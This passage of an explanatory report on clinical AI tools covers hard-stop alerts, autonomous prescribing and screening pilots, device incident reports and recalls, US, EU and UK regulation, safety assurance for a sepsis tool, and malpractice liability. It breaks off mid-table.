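Whether a block helps on balance depends on how often it stops an order that was right for the patient, and on what happens then. Let $e$ be the share of blocked orders that were right, $b$ the average harm prevented by blocking a wrong order, and $d$ the average harm done by delaying a right one. The block does more good than harm if

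$$(1-e)\,b > e\,d, \quad\text{or}\quad e < \frac{b}{b+d}$$

Suppose 2% of wrong orders would cause a serious bleed, and a long delay to a needed drug causes equally serious harm 10% of the time. Blocking orders is then worthwhile only if fewer than 17% of the blocked orders are correct. If a pharmacist can release an order in five minutes, and the risk from delay falls to 0.5%, the limit rises to 80%. A fast way to release orders can therefore make it worthwhile to use a rule that often blocks correct ones.

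The hospital also needs to consider what a soft stop, a warning that clinicians can dismiss, would have achieved. If 10 of 100 orders are right, a block with the slow release is better than doing nothing, because 10% is below the 17% limit. But if a soft stop persuades clinicians to cancel 50 of the 90 wrong orders, 10 of the remaining 50 are right. That is 20%, which is above the limit, so adding a block would do more harm than good. The case for a block weakens as clinicians respond more selectively to the warning, cancelling wrong orders and keeping right ones.

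Missing data can also make a sound rule block an order it should allow. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts about newer blood thinners, 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because the record was incomplete. A prescriber can dismiss such an alert in seconds, but a hard stop would have held up the order until someone else released it.

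A block is easiest to defend when the rule is narrow, the software has all the data the rule needs, exceptions are rare and someone can release the order quickly. An order for ten times the largest dose anyone uses is a good candidate for a block, because the software needs almost no information about the patient. Blocking duplicate orders is also reasonable for most laboratory tests, since a short delay seldom hurts anyone. One study in the hard-stop review found that such a block saved significantly more money than a soft stop.

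The metronidazole alert is poorly suited to blocking the order. The surgeon is giving one dose and reversing the warfarin, which a rule that matches drug names would not take into account. She also needs the antibiotic before the operation starts, possibly at three in the morning, when the only pharmacist on duty may be busy.

A hospital can tell that a rule is too broad if pharmacists release most of the orders it blocks, and that the release process is too slow for urgent drugs if it takes an hour. In the studies where clinicians accepted hard stops, researchers credited involving users early, making repeated revisions and responding quickly to complaints. In one, they also thought it helped that alerts were infrequent.

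### Insulin doses from a smart speaker

A hard stop prevents an action but doesn't choose another one. Some software goes further and makes decisions about patients without a clinician approving each one. The three examples below come from outside surgery.

The first tool adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients often start on a low dose and raise it until their morning blood sugar reaches a target, but the adjustments usually wait for clinic visits every three to six months. In the eight-week trial reported in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) gave 16 patients an Amazon smart speaker that asked each day about their blood sugar and insulin, then told them what dose to take. Clinicians adjusted the doses of another 16 patients in the usual way.

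| | Smart speaker | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the right dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Blood sugar under control at eight weeks | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Average number of dose adjustments | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Episodes of mildly low blood sugar | 11 | 10 |

The software had little freedom to choose doses. Before it started, the patient's clinician chose a protocol that set the first dose, the target and the instructions for changing the dose. The software followed fixed rules based on professional guidelines, including rules for very high or low blood sugar. Nayak and colleagues write that they did not design the system to let AI decide the dose independently. The AI handled the conversation. Clinicians could watch the readings on a website and change the protocol. They changed it once for each of four patients.

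This trial, which Emanuel and colleagues cite in their case for autonomous AI, is weak evidence that AI chooses doses better than a physician. The speaker's main advantage was probably that it checked in every day, while patients in both groups saw a diabetes clinician an average of 1.3 times. A nurse who phoned daily and followed the same protocol might have done as well, but at much greater cost.

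Another trial is consistent with this explanation, though it involved mealtime insulin for type 1 diabetes. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) describes a calculator that adapted its recommendations to each patient. It did not control blood sugar better than the ordinary calculator used by the comparison group. Patients also accepted fewer of the adaptive calculator's recommendations (78.7% against 93.5%), which may have hidden some benefit.

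The smart-speaker trial is too small to establish safety. Nobody had severe low blood sugar, but with 16 patients, the true risk over eight weeks could be as high as about one in six. Most of the data came from the patients' own reports, and blood sugar got worse under usual care, which could have made the speaker look better than it would elsewhere. The trial is better evidence that a clinician can approve a set of rules once and leave routine adjustments to software.

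### Eye screening without an eye specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, though early treatment prevents many cases. Many patients do not get the regular eye examinations they need, partly because there are too few ophthalmologists. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which analyses photographs of the retina in a primary care clinic and reports whether the patient needs to see a specialist. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), it was the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any specialty. No physician reviews the images at the clinic, but an ophthalmologist still makes the final diagnosis and decides on treatment.

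In trials with 900 patients, the system detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it would find 87, miss 13, and refer about 84 healthy people, so nearly half of its referrals would be unnecessary. That error is tolerable in screening because the specialist can correct it. The 13 missed patients are in more danger, since they might put off another examination after a reassuring result, though they could still be no worse off than if nobody had examined their eyes.

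The manufacturer says more than 1,000 clinics have the system, but *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis in which fewer than 5% of people with diabetes received AI screening of this kind between 2019 and 2023, even though US doctors gained a billing code for it in 2021. Specialists confirmed disease more often among those the AI had screened. The software may have found disease that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, or clinics may have used it mainly for patients who were overdue for an examination and more likely to have damage.

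Companies are still releasing new systems. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three studies of one system, AEYE-DS, covering more than 1,200 patients. Some of the researchers work for the system's maker.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to have an AI from the company Doctronic renew a prescription for $4, under an agreement that waives some state rules. The AI can renew about 190 medicines, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections are excluded. The AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

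The plan removes supervision in stages. Physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before they go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The AI then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it, as Nonalgorithmic explains in *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

Utah published results after five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a blood test, for the rest. They thought 31% of the referrals were too cautious. In every 1,000 cases, the AI would have renewed about 65 prescriptions that a physician wanted to look into further and referred about 87 that physicians thought it could have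 handled.

The 91% is less reassuring than it looks, because the physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician could both wrongly approve the renewal. The physicians were also reviewing the AI's recommendation, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it.

Four researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no evidence in the public documents that the system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes, although some of the listed drugs, such as levothyroxine for the thyroid, require blood tests. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to the patient's health record, and compares the benefits with the information that prescribers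 elsewhere usually have when they renew a drug. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may also approve a refill without opening the latest blood test, though the doctor can usually look it up if something seems wrong.

Doctronic reported later figures to the state, covering January to September. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Patients may have abandoned some of the others or asked for drugs that were not on the list. Of the renewals they reviewed, physicians flagged 13 for safety concerns, and both reviewers disagreed with the AI each time. The company reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the data for the state.

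The AI has also done little by itself. Retrospective supervision of a group of medicines ends only after 1,250 requests, so with 2,317 requests in total, at most one group could have reached that point by the end of September. The pilot has so far tested an AI whose work physicians check, and its results provide almost no evidence about what happens when they stop checking.

Utah's medical licensing board asked the state in April to suspend its AI prescription pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every decision, according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026). The state later dropped two drugs from the pilot's list.

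Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced in October. One lets August AI refill prescriptions after checking them against a database of the patient's medicines, which should catch some interactions but would not reveal an abnormal blood test. Another goes further than Doctronic's by letting Nolla Health's app write first prescriptions for acne. The app can choose among only eight creams and gels, which usually cause no more than redness, dryness and peeling, so its mistakes should do less harm than a wrong dose of a heart drug.

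Physician supervision of Nolla will also shrink. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and review those for the next 400 weekly. After that, a physician will check at least 10% of prescriptions each month. If the app writes 200 prescriptions a month and 1% are wrong, a physician who checks 20 and recognises every error has an 18% chance of finding at least one in a given month. Over a year the chance rises to 91%, but by then about 24 patients would have received a wrong prescription.

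## What must be shown before a clinical tool is relied on?

In 2021 the device company Acclarent added AI to TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. TruDi had been on sale for about three years by then, and the FDA had received eight reports of problems with it, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The agency has received at least 100 since the change, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

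The later reports describe at least ten injured patients. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury, and that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

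### What the TruDi reports can show

Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). That is a large increase, but calculating a rate of harm also requires the number of operations, which the reports don't include. Suppose surgeons used TruDi in 10,000 operations before the change and 125,000 afterwards. The rate would be eight reports per 10,000 operations in both periods. If they used it in only 20,000 operations afterwards, the rate would have risen from eight to 50 per 10,000.

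The count of reports is also unreliable. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident and may never hear about other incidents. Surgeons might have become more willing to report problems once they knew the product contained AI.

Finding the cause of an injury is harder still. Sinus surgeons work close to the brain and the carotid arteries and can injure either even when they use no software. TruDi also tracked instruments before it had AI, so a wrong position on the screen could come from the tracking rather than the AI. An investigator would need to know whether the AI was running, what the screen showed and where the instrument really was.

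Reports about another product show how much an investigation can change the apparent number of errors. The FDA received at least 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found one missed event. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the count of 16 wasn't a reliable measure of the AI's errors either. The TruDi reports are a good reason to investigate, but they don't establish whether the AI was at fault.

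### Recalls of AI devices

A recall is firmer evidence of a fault, because the manufacturer or regulator has decided that something needs correcting. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Of those recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all devices cleared by the same route.

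The 43% is a share of recalls, and 96.6% of AI devices had no recall in their first year. The figure may exaggerate how early AI devices fail, because many of them are new, and a device cleared eleven months ago can't yet have had a recall in its third year.

Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for manufacturer type, specialty and clearance period. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and also found that manufacturers recalled more of those without a clinical performance study (7.8%) than of those with one (2.6%).

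Testing may have caught faults before the devices went on sale, but the two groups may also have contained different products. In the same data, the recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for that difference.

Ren and colleagues also found that the most common problem among the recalled devices was that people had not used the software as its maker expected. Reports mentioned this problem for 12 of the 43 devices. An accuracy test on stored scans would miss this kind of problem, because nobody has to use the device during the test.

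### What US law exempts

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from FDA clearance, if it meets four criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on how it reads them, can be summarised as follows:

1. **Data:** the software does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
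2. **Information:** it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. **Recommendation:** it supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. **Review:** it lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

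The FDA reissued this guidance twice in January 2026, replacing a version from 2022. The FDA still holds that software giving a specific directive fails the recommendation criterion, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is a program that recommends a single antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

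National Law Review points out that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether only one option is appropriate. For uncomplicated appendicitis, a surgeon might reasonably offer either an operation or antibiotics. A program that recommended only an operation might therefore fall outside the new policy, even if most surgeons would agree with the recommendation.

The FDA also removed the 2022 version's discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions under the recommendation criterion, and lawyers disagreed about the effect. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concluded that the agency had relaxed its position on both factors and so allowed more uses without device regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concluded that the limit on urgent use had moved to the review criterion and that the overall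 approach had not changed.

The FDA's text supports Covington. Under the review criterion, the agency "does not consider software functions intended for a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the advice. It also argues there that urgency makes automation bias worse. The 6 January version still had a stray reference to urgent decisions under the recommendation criterion, which may have added to the confusion. The FDA deleted that reference on 29 January.

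Covington also notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". This matters in suspected appendicitis, where a surgeon can usually take an hour to check how a program reached its advice, but some patients with the same symptoms have a perforated bowel and can't wait. An appendicitis program could resemble either a program that directs patients with long-standing back pain to a type of care, which the FDA treats as a low priority for enforcement, or a similar program for acute back pain after an injury, which the FDA treats as a device.

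The guidance does not name particular products, but its examples suggest how the FDA would treat the tools a surgeon uses.

| Tool | Closest example in the guidance | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Reference database | Matching a patient's details to guidelines or published studies | Exempt if the surgeon can review the basis for its answers |
| Drug-interaction alert | Notice of a known interaction | Exempt on the same condition |
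| Surgical risk calculator | Risk of death and complications 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Operative guidance | 3D model made from a CT scan to guide chest surgery | Regulated device |

Software can become a device when its maker adds a function. A reference database that reads one blood glucose result from the patient's record is using medical information, but it becomes a device if it analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor, because those readings form a pattern. A risk calculator would also become a device if it used near real-time measurements during an operation to warn that the patient might die.

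The guidance is less clear about hard stops, which block a clinician's order. Its examples include software that notifies a clinician of a drug interaction or advises cancelling a duplicate test, but no hard stops. A hospital that turned such a notice into a hard stop would find it harder to argue that the software did not direct the clinician's judgement.

Under the review criterion, a physician must be able to check the software's advice, but physicians who can check it may still be misled, as some were by CORA's citations. For software without such an obvious source, the FDA recommends describing the algorithm, its data and its validation in plain language, though a surgeon on call is unlikely to read that description before acting.

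FDA clearance doesn't prove that a tool helps patients. Most AI devices reach the market by the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues linked only 34 of 1,357 cleared AI devices to registered trials (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026). Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness.

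The true number is probably higher than three, because the researchers found trials through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed any that a hospital ran after clearance. Many more devices have some clinical evidence, including 505 of the 903 that Ren and colleagues studied, but a study of whether software reads scans correctly does not show whether patients lived longer.

### Duties in Europe and the UK

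Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, by contrast, software intended to inform the diagnosis or treatment of an individual patient generally counts as a medical device, even if a clinician can check its reasoning. It usually needs an independent assessment before sale. Manufacturers must publish field safety notices when they correct a safety problem. Ren and colleagues found 179 such notices covering 39 of the 903 devices they studied.

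The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including AI medical devices that need an independent assessment. As passed in 2024, the Act applied the requirements to these devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as August 2028. Under either timetable, the requirements did not yet bind device makers in December 2026.

Great Britain has its own device regulations and has not adopted the AI Act. In England, the NHS also has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to keep a log of hazards and write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. DCB0160 requires the organisation that installs the software to do the same. The second safety case is needed because some hazards depend on the hospital. For example, a drug alert that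 is safe in a hospital with a pharmacist on duty all night may be unsafe in one with no pharmacist on site overnight.

### Saying what the tool is for

Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a tool is acceptably safe for a stated use, before release and while in service. A hospital could gather this evidence and build the argument in this order, stopping if a step goes badly.

| Step | What it should establish | Warning sign |
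|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Who will use the tool, for which patients and decisions | Surgeons and the manufacturer describe different uses |
| Hazard analysis | How it could hurt someone, and what would prevent that | A serious hazard has no workable safeguard |
| Local testing | How accurate it is on the hospital's own patients | It does much worse than in published studies |
| Silent running | Whether it works on live cases with its output hidden | Data arrive late, or it produces too many alerts |
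| Early live study | How a few closely supervised clinicians use it | They follow dangerous advice |
| Outcome trial | Whether patients do better | Patients gain nothing or come to harm |
| Monitoring | Whether it stays safe in routine use | Serious errors pass a limit set beforehand |
| Withdrawal | Whether staff can switch it off safely | Nobody remembers how to work without it |

A tool's intended use must be stated specifically enough that a test could prove the statement wrong. "Helps surgeons manage appendicitis" is too vague because it could describe almost anything. If the stated use is "Estimates the probability of appendicitis in adults with less than three days of abdominal pain, for a surgeon deciding whether to order a CT scan", the hospital knows whom to test the tool on and when not to use it.

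A study in *JAMA Surgery* in January 2026 shows a mismatch between surgeons' expectations of a product and its capabilities. Thornton and colleagues interviewed 30 surgeons and 17 people who had led the introduction of the Operating Room Black Box at three large academic centres. The system records video and other data during operations. The centres used it to store surgical videos, flag cases for review and rate how well teams followed the safety checklist, according to Maikhuri's *Gaps Between Surgeon Expectations and Real-World Effects of Intraoperative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

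Interviewees reported that the AI needed much more training before it was usable, that the data was slow and difficult to access, that the AI had limited ability to predict complications, and that it had produced little academic work. The centres had installed three functions, none of which was predicting complications, so some of the disappointment probably came from what people thought AI should do. Courtney Balentine, one of the researchers, told HCPLive in *Bringing AI to the OR* that misunderstandings often persisted even where leaders had worked hard to explain the system.

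Seventeen of the surgeons were neutral about the technology, 11 were positive and two were negative. Interviews can't show whether it made operations safer, and three academic centres may not resemble smaller hospitals. But misunderstanding what a system does matters for safety as well as morale, because a surgeon who wrongly believes that it predicts complications might be reassured when it gives no warning.

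### Following one hazard through a sepsis tool

The most useful published example of hazard analysis concerns the AI Clinician, an intensive care tool developed at Imperial College London to guide the treatment of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail, and surgeons see it in patients with a perforated bowel, among others. Doctors raise the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and, if those aren't enough, drugs called vasopressors. The AI Clinician suggests doses of both.

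The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning to learn from past cases which choices tended to earn the most reward. Its developers originally set a positive reward if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and a negative one if the patient had died. Critics worried that it would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. The developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that it might have learned some wrong decisions and was not ready for clinical use.

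In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied a method from safety engineering and defined four hazards, which covered giving too much or too little of each treatment. One was leaving dangerously low blood pressure untreated, which can lead to organ failure and death.

To test for this hazard by computer, the researchers defined it as a mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg, with no vasopressor and no more than 20 millilitres of fluid an hour. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) gives the traditional treatment target as above 65 mmHg. There is no agreed definition of low blood pressure, so the researchers repeated the analysis with other thresholds.

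The records contained 984,269 treatment decisions by clinicians. Blood pressure was below 55 at 29,089 of them, and at 15,630 of those (53.7%) the clinicians had left it untreated, by this definition. Some of these were probably mistakes, but more than half is too many to be mostly carelessness. The clinicians tended to leave low pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise relatively well. The data also included some dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment, although the researchers had tried to exclude them.

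The original AI Clinician would have left low pressure untreated less often than the clinicians did. To reduce the hazard further, the researchers changed what the software learned from:

$$\text{total reward} = \text{reward for survival} - 30 \times \text{number of hazardous decisions}$$

They chose the penalty of 30 points by trial and error and applied it to all four hazards. Together, these gave the following totals.

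| Who chose the treatment | Hazardous decisions | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained version made 12% fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians, but it still made them at about 1 in 52 decision points, because a penalty discourages a decision without ruling it out. A separate rule could warn the doctor whenever the software proposed leaving very low blood pressure untreated. A warning would probably be better than a block, because the records suggest that doctors sometimes have a reason not to treat it.

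Retraining also made the tool recommend low doses of vasopressors more often, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure. The researchers wanted this for patients with low pressure, but some of the extra doses might have gone to patients with normal pressure, which was the critics' original concern. Tests for the four hazards would not detect this, because the vasopressor overdose hazard covers only the maximum dose in someone with high blood pressure. A complete analysis would add vasopressor doses given to patients with normal pressure as a hazard and run the tests again.

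The comparison with clinicians has a more basic limit, because no patient received the AI's treatment. The researchers counted what it would have recommended in situations created by clinicians' earlier decisions, but did not assess what its doses would have done to patients. Festor and colleagues describe their work as necessary but not sufficient, and left testing in a working hospital for later. Four years later, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) found that most evidence for AI-guided fluid treatment still came from past records.

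### From old records to live operations

Tests on local patients can reveal failures that don't appear in a manufacturer's data. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe an evaluation in which the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system used at many US hospitals, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A hospital could discover such failures from its own records before nurses receive any alerts.

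The number of cases needed depends on how dangerous a mistake would be. If a tool makes no serious errors in $n$ cases, the highest error rate reasonably consistent with that result (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval) is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a tool makes no serious errors in 300 test cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. After 50 successful demonstrations, the rate could still be nearly 6%. To show that serious errors occur less than once in 1,000 cases, a hospital would need about 3,000 cases without one.

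Old records are also tidier than live data. Silent running tests the tool on current patients while hiding its output from the people treating them. The Leeds researchers effectively did this in 1971.

Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, took the same approach in the operating room, running several AI programs during three keyhole gallbladder removals in Strasbourg. The programs identified the stage of the operation, the instruments and the anatomy, and assessed whether the surgeon had achieved the "critical view of safety". Surgeons should obtain this clear view of the structures before cutting, to avoid injuring the bile duct.

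The programs analysed a secondary video signal, so a crash could not interrupt the surgeon's own picture. Engineers watched the AI's markings on another screen, and the surgeons never saw them. Nothing malfunctioned, and all three patients went home the same day. The AI could not influence the operations, so the patients' recovery is not evidence for or against its benefits. By the formula above, three operations without a malfunction are consistent with a malfunction rate as high as 63%. The study showed that the set-up could work, but a hospital would need many more operations to learn how often it fails.

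Hiding the tool's output from surgeons protects patients but doesn't show how surgeons respond to it, so the next step is a small live study. DECIDE-AI, a 27-item checklist for reporting such studies, covers the intended use, the users, the safety results and how people worked with the tool. Mascagni and colleagues followed it even though their surgeons saw no advice. Following the checklist makes a study easier to judge but doesn't mean the tool performed well. Two other guidelines, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, cover the plans and results of later trials, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*.

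Researchers can calculate a surgeon's adoption and resistance rates if a live study records her plan before she sees the tool's answer. The study could also show whether operating surgeons notice safeguards such as the confidence labels tested on recorded pituitary surgery.

An outcome trial then tests whether patients do better with the tool. An accurate, easy-to-use tool may not help patients if doctors would have made the same decisions anyway or if its alerts lead to unnecessary treatment. Festor and colleagues mention a trial in which alerts about acute kidney injury showed possible harm in some settings. This is a good reason to test even tools that seem clearly helpful.

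Requiring a large trial for every tool would be excessive. A hospital can let surgeons search guidelines without one, provided the database reproduces them correctly. The case for a trial is much stronger if the tool will change who has an operation or where a surgeon cuts.

Even a good trial may be too small to detect rare injuries. Suppose one sinus operation in 1,000 damages a major artery, and a new navigation tool doubles that risk. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few surgical trials are close to that size, so someone has to keep counting injuries after the tool enters routine use.

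### Monitoring and switching off

Useful monitoring starts with collecting the figures missing from the TruDi reports. For each operation, the hospital could record whether the AI was on, which version was running, what it displayed and whether the patient had a complication. The hospital would then know how often the AI was used as well as how many problems occurred, and could compare versions. Hospitals would also need to pool their records, because one hospital might see a major artery injury only once in many years.

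They shouldn't assume that a regulator will spot the problem first. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A spokesperson for the health department, which includes the FDA, said the agency still applied the same rigorous standards and was recruiting. Recalls can also take years to resolve. When the study by Lee and colleagues ended, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

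Before a hospital gets used to a tool, it should decide what would make it stop using the tool. Suppose it expects one serious error in every 1,000 uses and agrees to pause if it sees four in a batch of 1,000. Even if the tool performs as expected, about 2% of batches will have four or more errors by chance, so a hospital that checks twelve batches has about a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. Reaching the limit should therefore trigger a pause and an investigation, and the hospital should withdraw the tool permanently only if the investigation finds a fault.

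Evidence that a tool is safe may no longer apply after a software update. TruDi was a familiar product when Acclarent added AI to it, but surgeons' experience with the old version could not show whether the new one was safe. A small correction to the display might need only a few checks, but a new algorithm for finding anatomy should go through hazard analysis and silent running again, even if the product's name and screen stay the same.

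Switching the tool off must also be safe. If a navigation system fails halfway through an operation, the surgeon needs to know at once that its display is unreliable, and she needs another way to find her position or a safe point to stop. The team can rehearse this before the first patient. Surgeons who have used the system for years should rehearse it again, because the colonoscopy study suggests that people may do worse without a tool they have come to depend on.

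## Who has the legal authority, and who is liable?

Even a well-tested tool will sometimes give bad advice, and a patient harmed by that advice may sue. The treating clinician usually has the legal authority to decide, whatever the software recommends, so the patient's lawyers are likely to examine the clinician's decision first.

In both the United States and Germany, a patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026). Courts used to judge a breach mainly by the profession's customary practice, but they now increasingly ask what a competent physician would have done in the same circumstances. In the US, a lay jury usually answers that question after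 hearing experts hired by each side. German judges rely heavily on a court-appointed expert.

A surgeon who makes a reasonable decision isn't legally liable just because it turns out badly. But decision-support software can record what it advised and when, and the patient's lawyers can compare that record with what she did.

### One surgeon, four outcomes

Suppose the scan of the man with appendicitis shows no perforation. The surgeon plans to operate in the morning, within the 24 hours described as safe in the emergency surgery guidelines. At 10 p.m., an AI tool predicts that the appendix will soon perforate and recommends operating at once.

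| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She follows it** | She operates before the appendix perforates. The advice caused no injury, so there is little to sue over. | The appendix could have waited, and the patient has a stroke after she hurriedly reverses his warfarin. The surgeon, the maker or the hospital may be liable. |
| **She rejects it** | The appendix perforates overnight. The surgeon is the likeliest target of a claim. | She operates in the morning and the patient recovers. Rejecting the advice caused no injury. |

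If the patient has a stroke, the surgeon can argue that operating the same night is also ordinary practice. Her defence would be much weaker if she had given ten times the usual dose of a drug on the tool's recommendation, because a reasonable surgeon would have questioned that dose.

The patient might also bring a product liability claim against the maker, arguing that the software was dangerously designed or lacked adequate warnings. He might sue the hospital for installing the tool without testing it, or for ignoring earlier errors. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the ethics and law, notes that traditional doctrine places liability on clinicians, and that the law will have to divide it among clinicians, developers, manufacturers and hospitals as AI becomes more autonomous. It adds that opaque software makes it hard to prove what caused an error. The patients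 suing over the TruDi navigation system face a similar difficulty, since they need to connect their injuries to the AI.

If the appendix perforates overnight, the surgeon can again say that she followed ordinary practice, and the patient's lawyer can reply that a correct warning was on her screen. The patient would still have to prove that an earlier operation would have prevented the perforation. The surgeon's best protection is probably a note written that evening explaining why she waited, for example because reversing the warfarin quickly was also risky.

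In all four cases she was free to choose. If a hard stop had prevented her from ordering a treatment the patient needed, some of the responsibility would shift from her to the hospital that set the block.

Surgeons also can't assess the reasoning of opaque software. Cahill, Duffourc and Gerke, in *The AI-enhanced surgeon*, argue that surgeons do not necessarily need to understand how such a tool reached its recommendation in the middle of an operation, but they do need to know that it works as promised. This is a sensible standard for a decision that has to be made in seconds, and surgeons already rely on monitors whose workings few of them could explain. But it makes the surgeon's defence depend on evidence that someone else collected, such as the hospital's own tests. The FDA, by contrast, exempts software from device rules only if the professional can review the basis for its advice.

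Cahill and colleagues expect that using opaque tools will probably become part of the legal standard of care if the tools clearly benefit surgical patients. A surgeon who ignores a new tool today can point out that most of her colleagues don't use it either, but she may have to explain her decision once most of them do.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

Too few negligence cases have involved medical AI to show how courts treat them, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) described a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. She was harmed in every version. Participants rated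 from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who stood in for court-appointed experts. Higher ratings mean a lower risk of liability.

| What the physician did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
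|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave standard care, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
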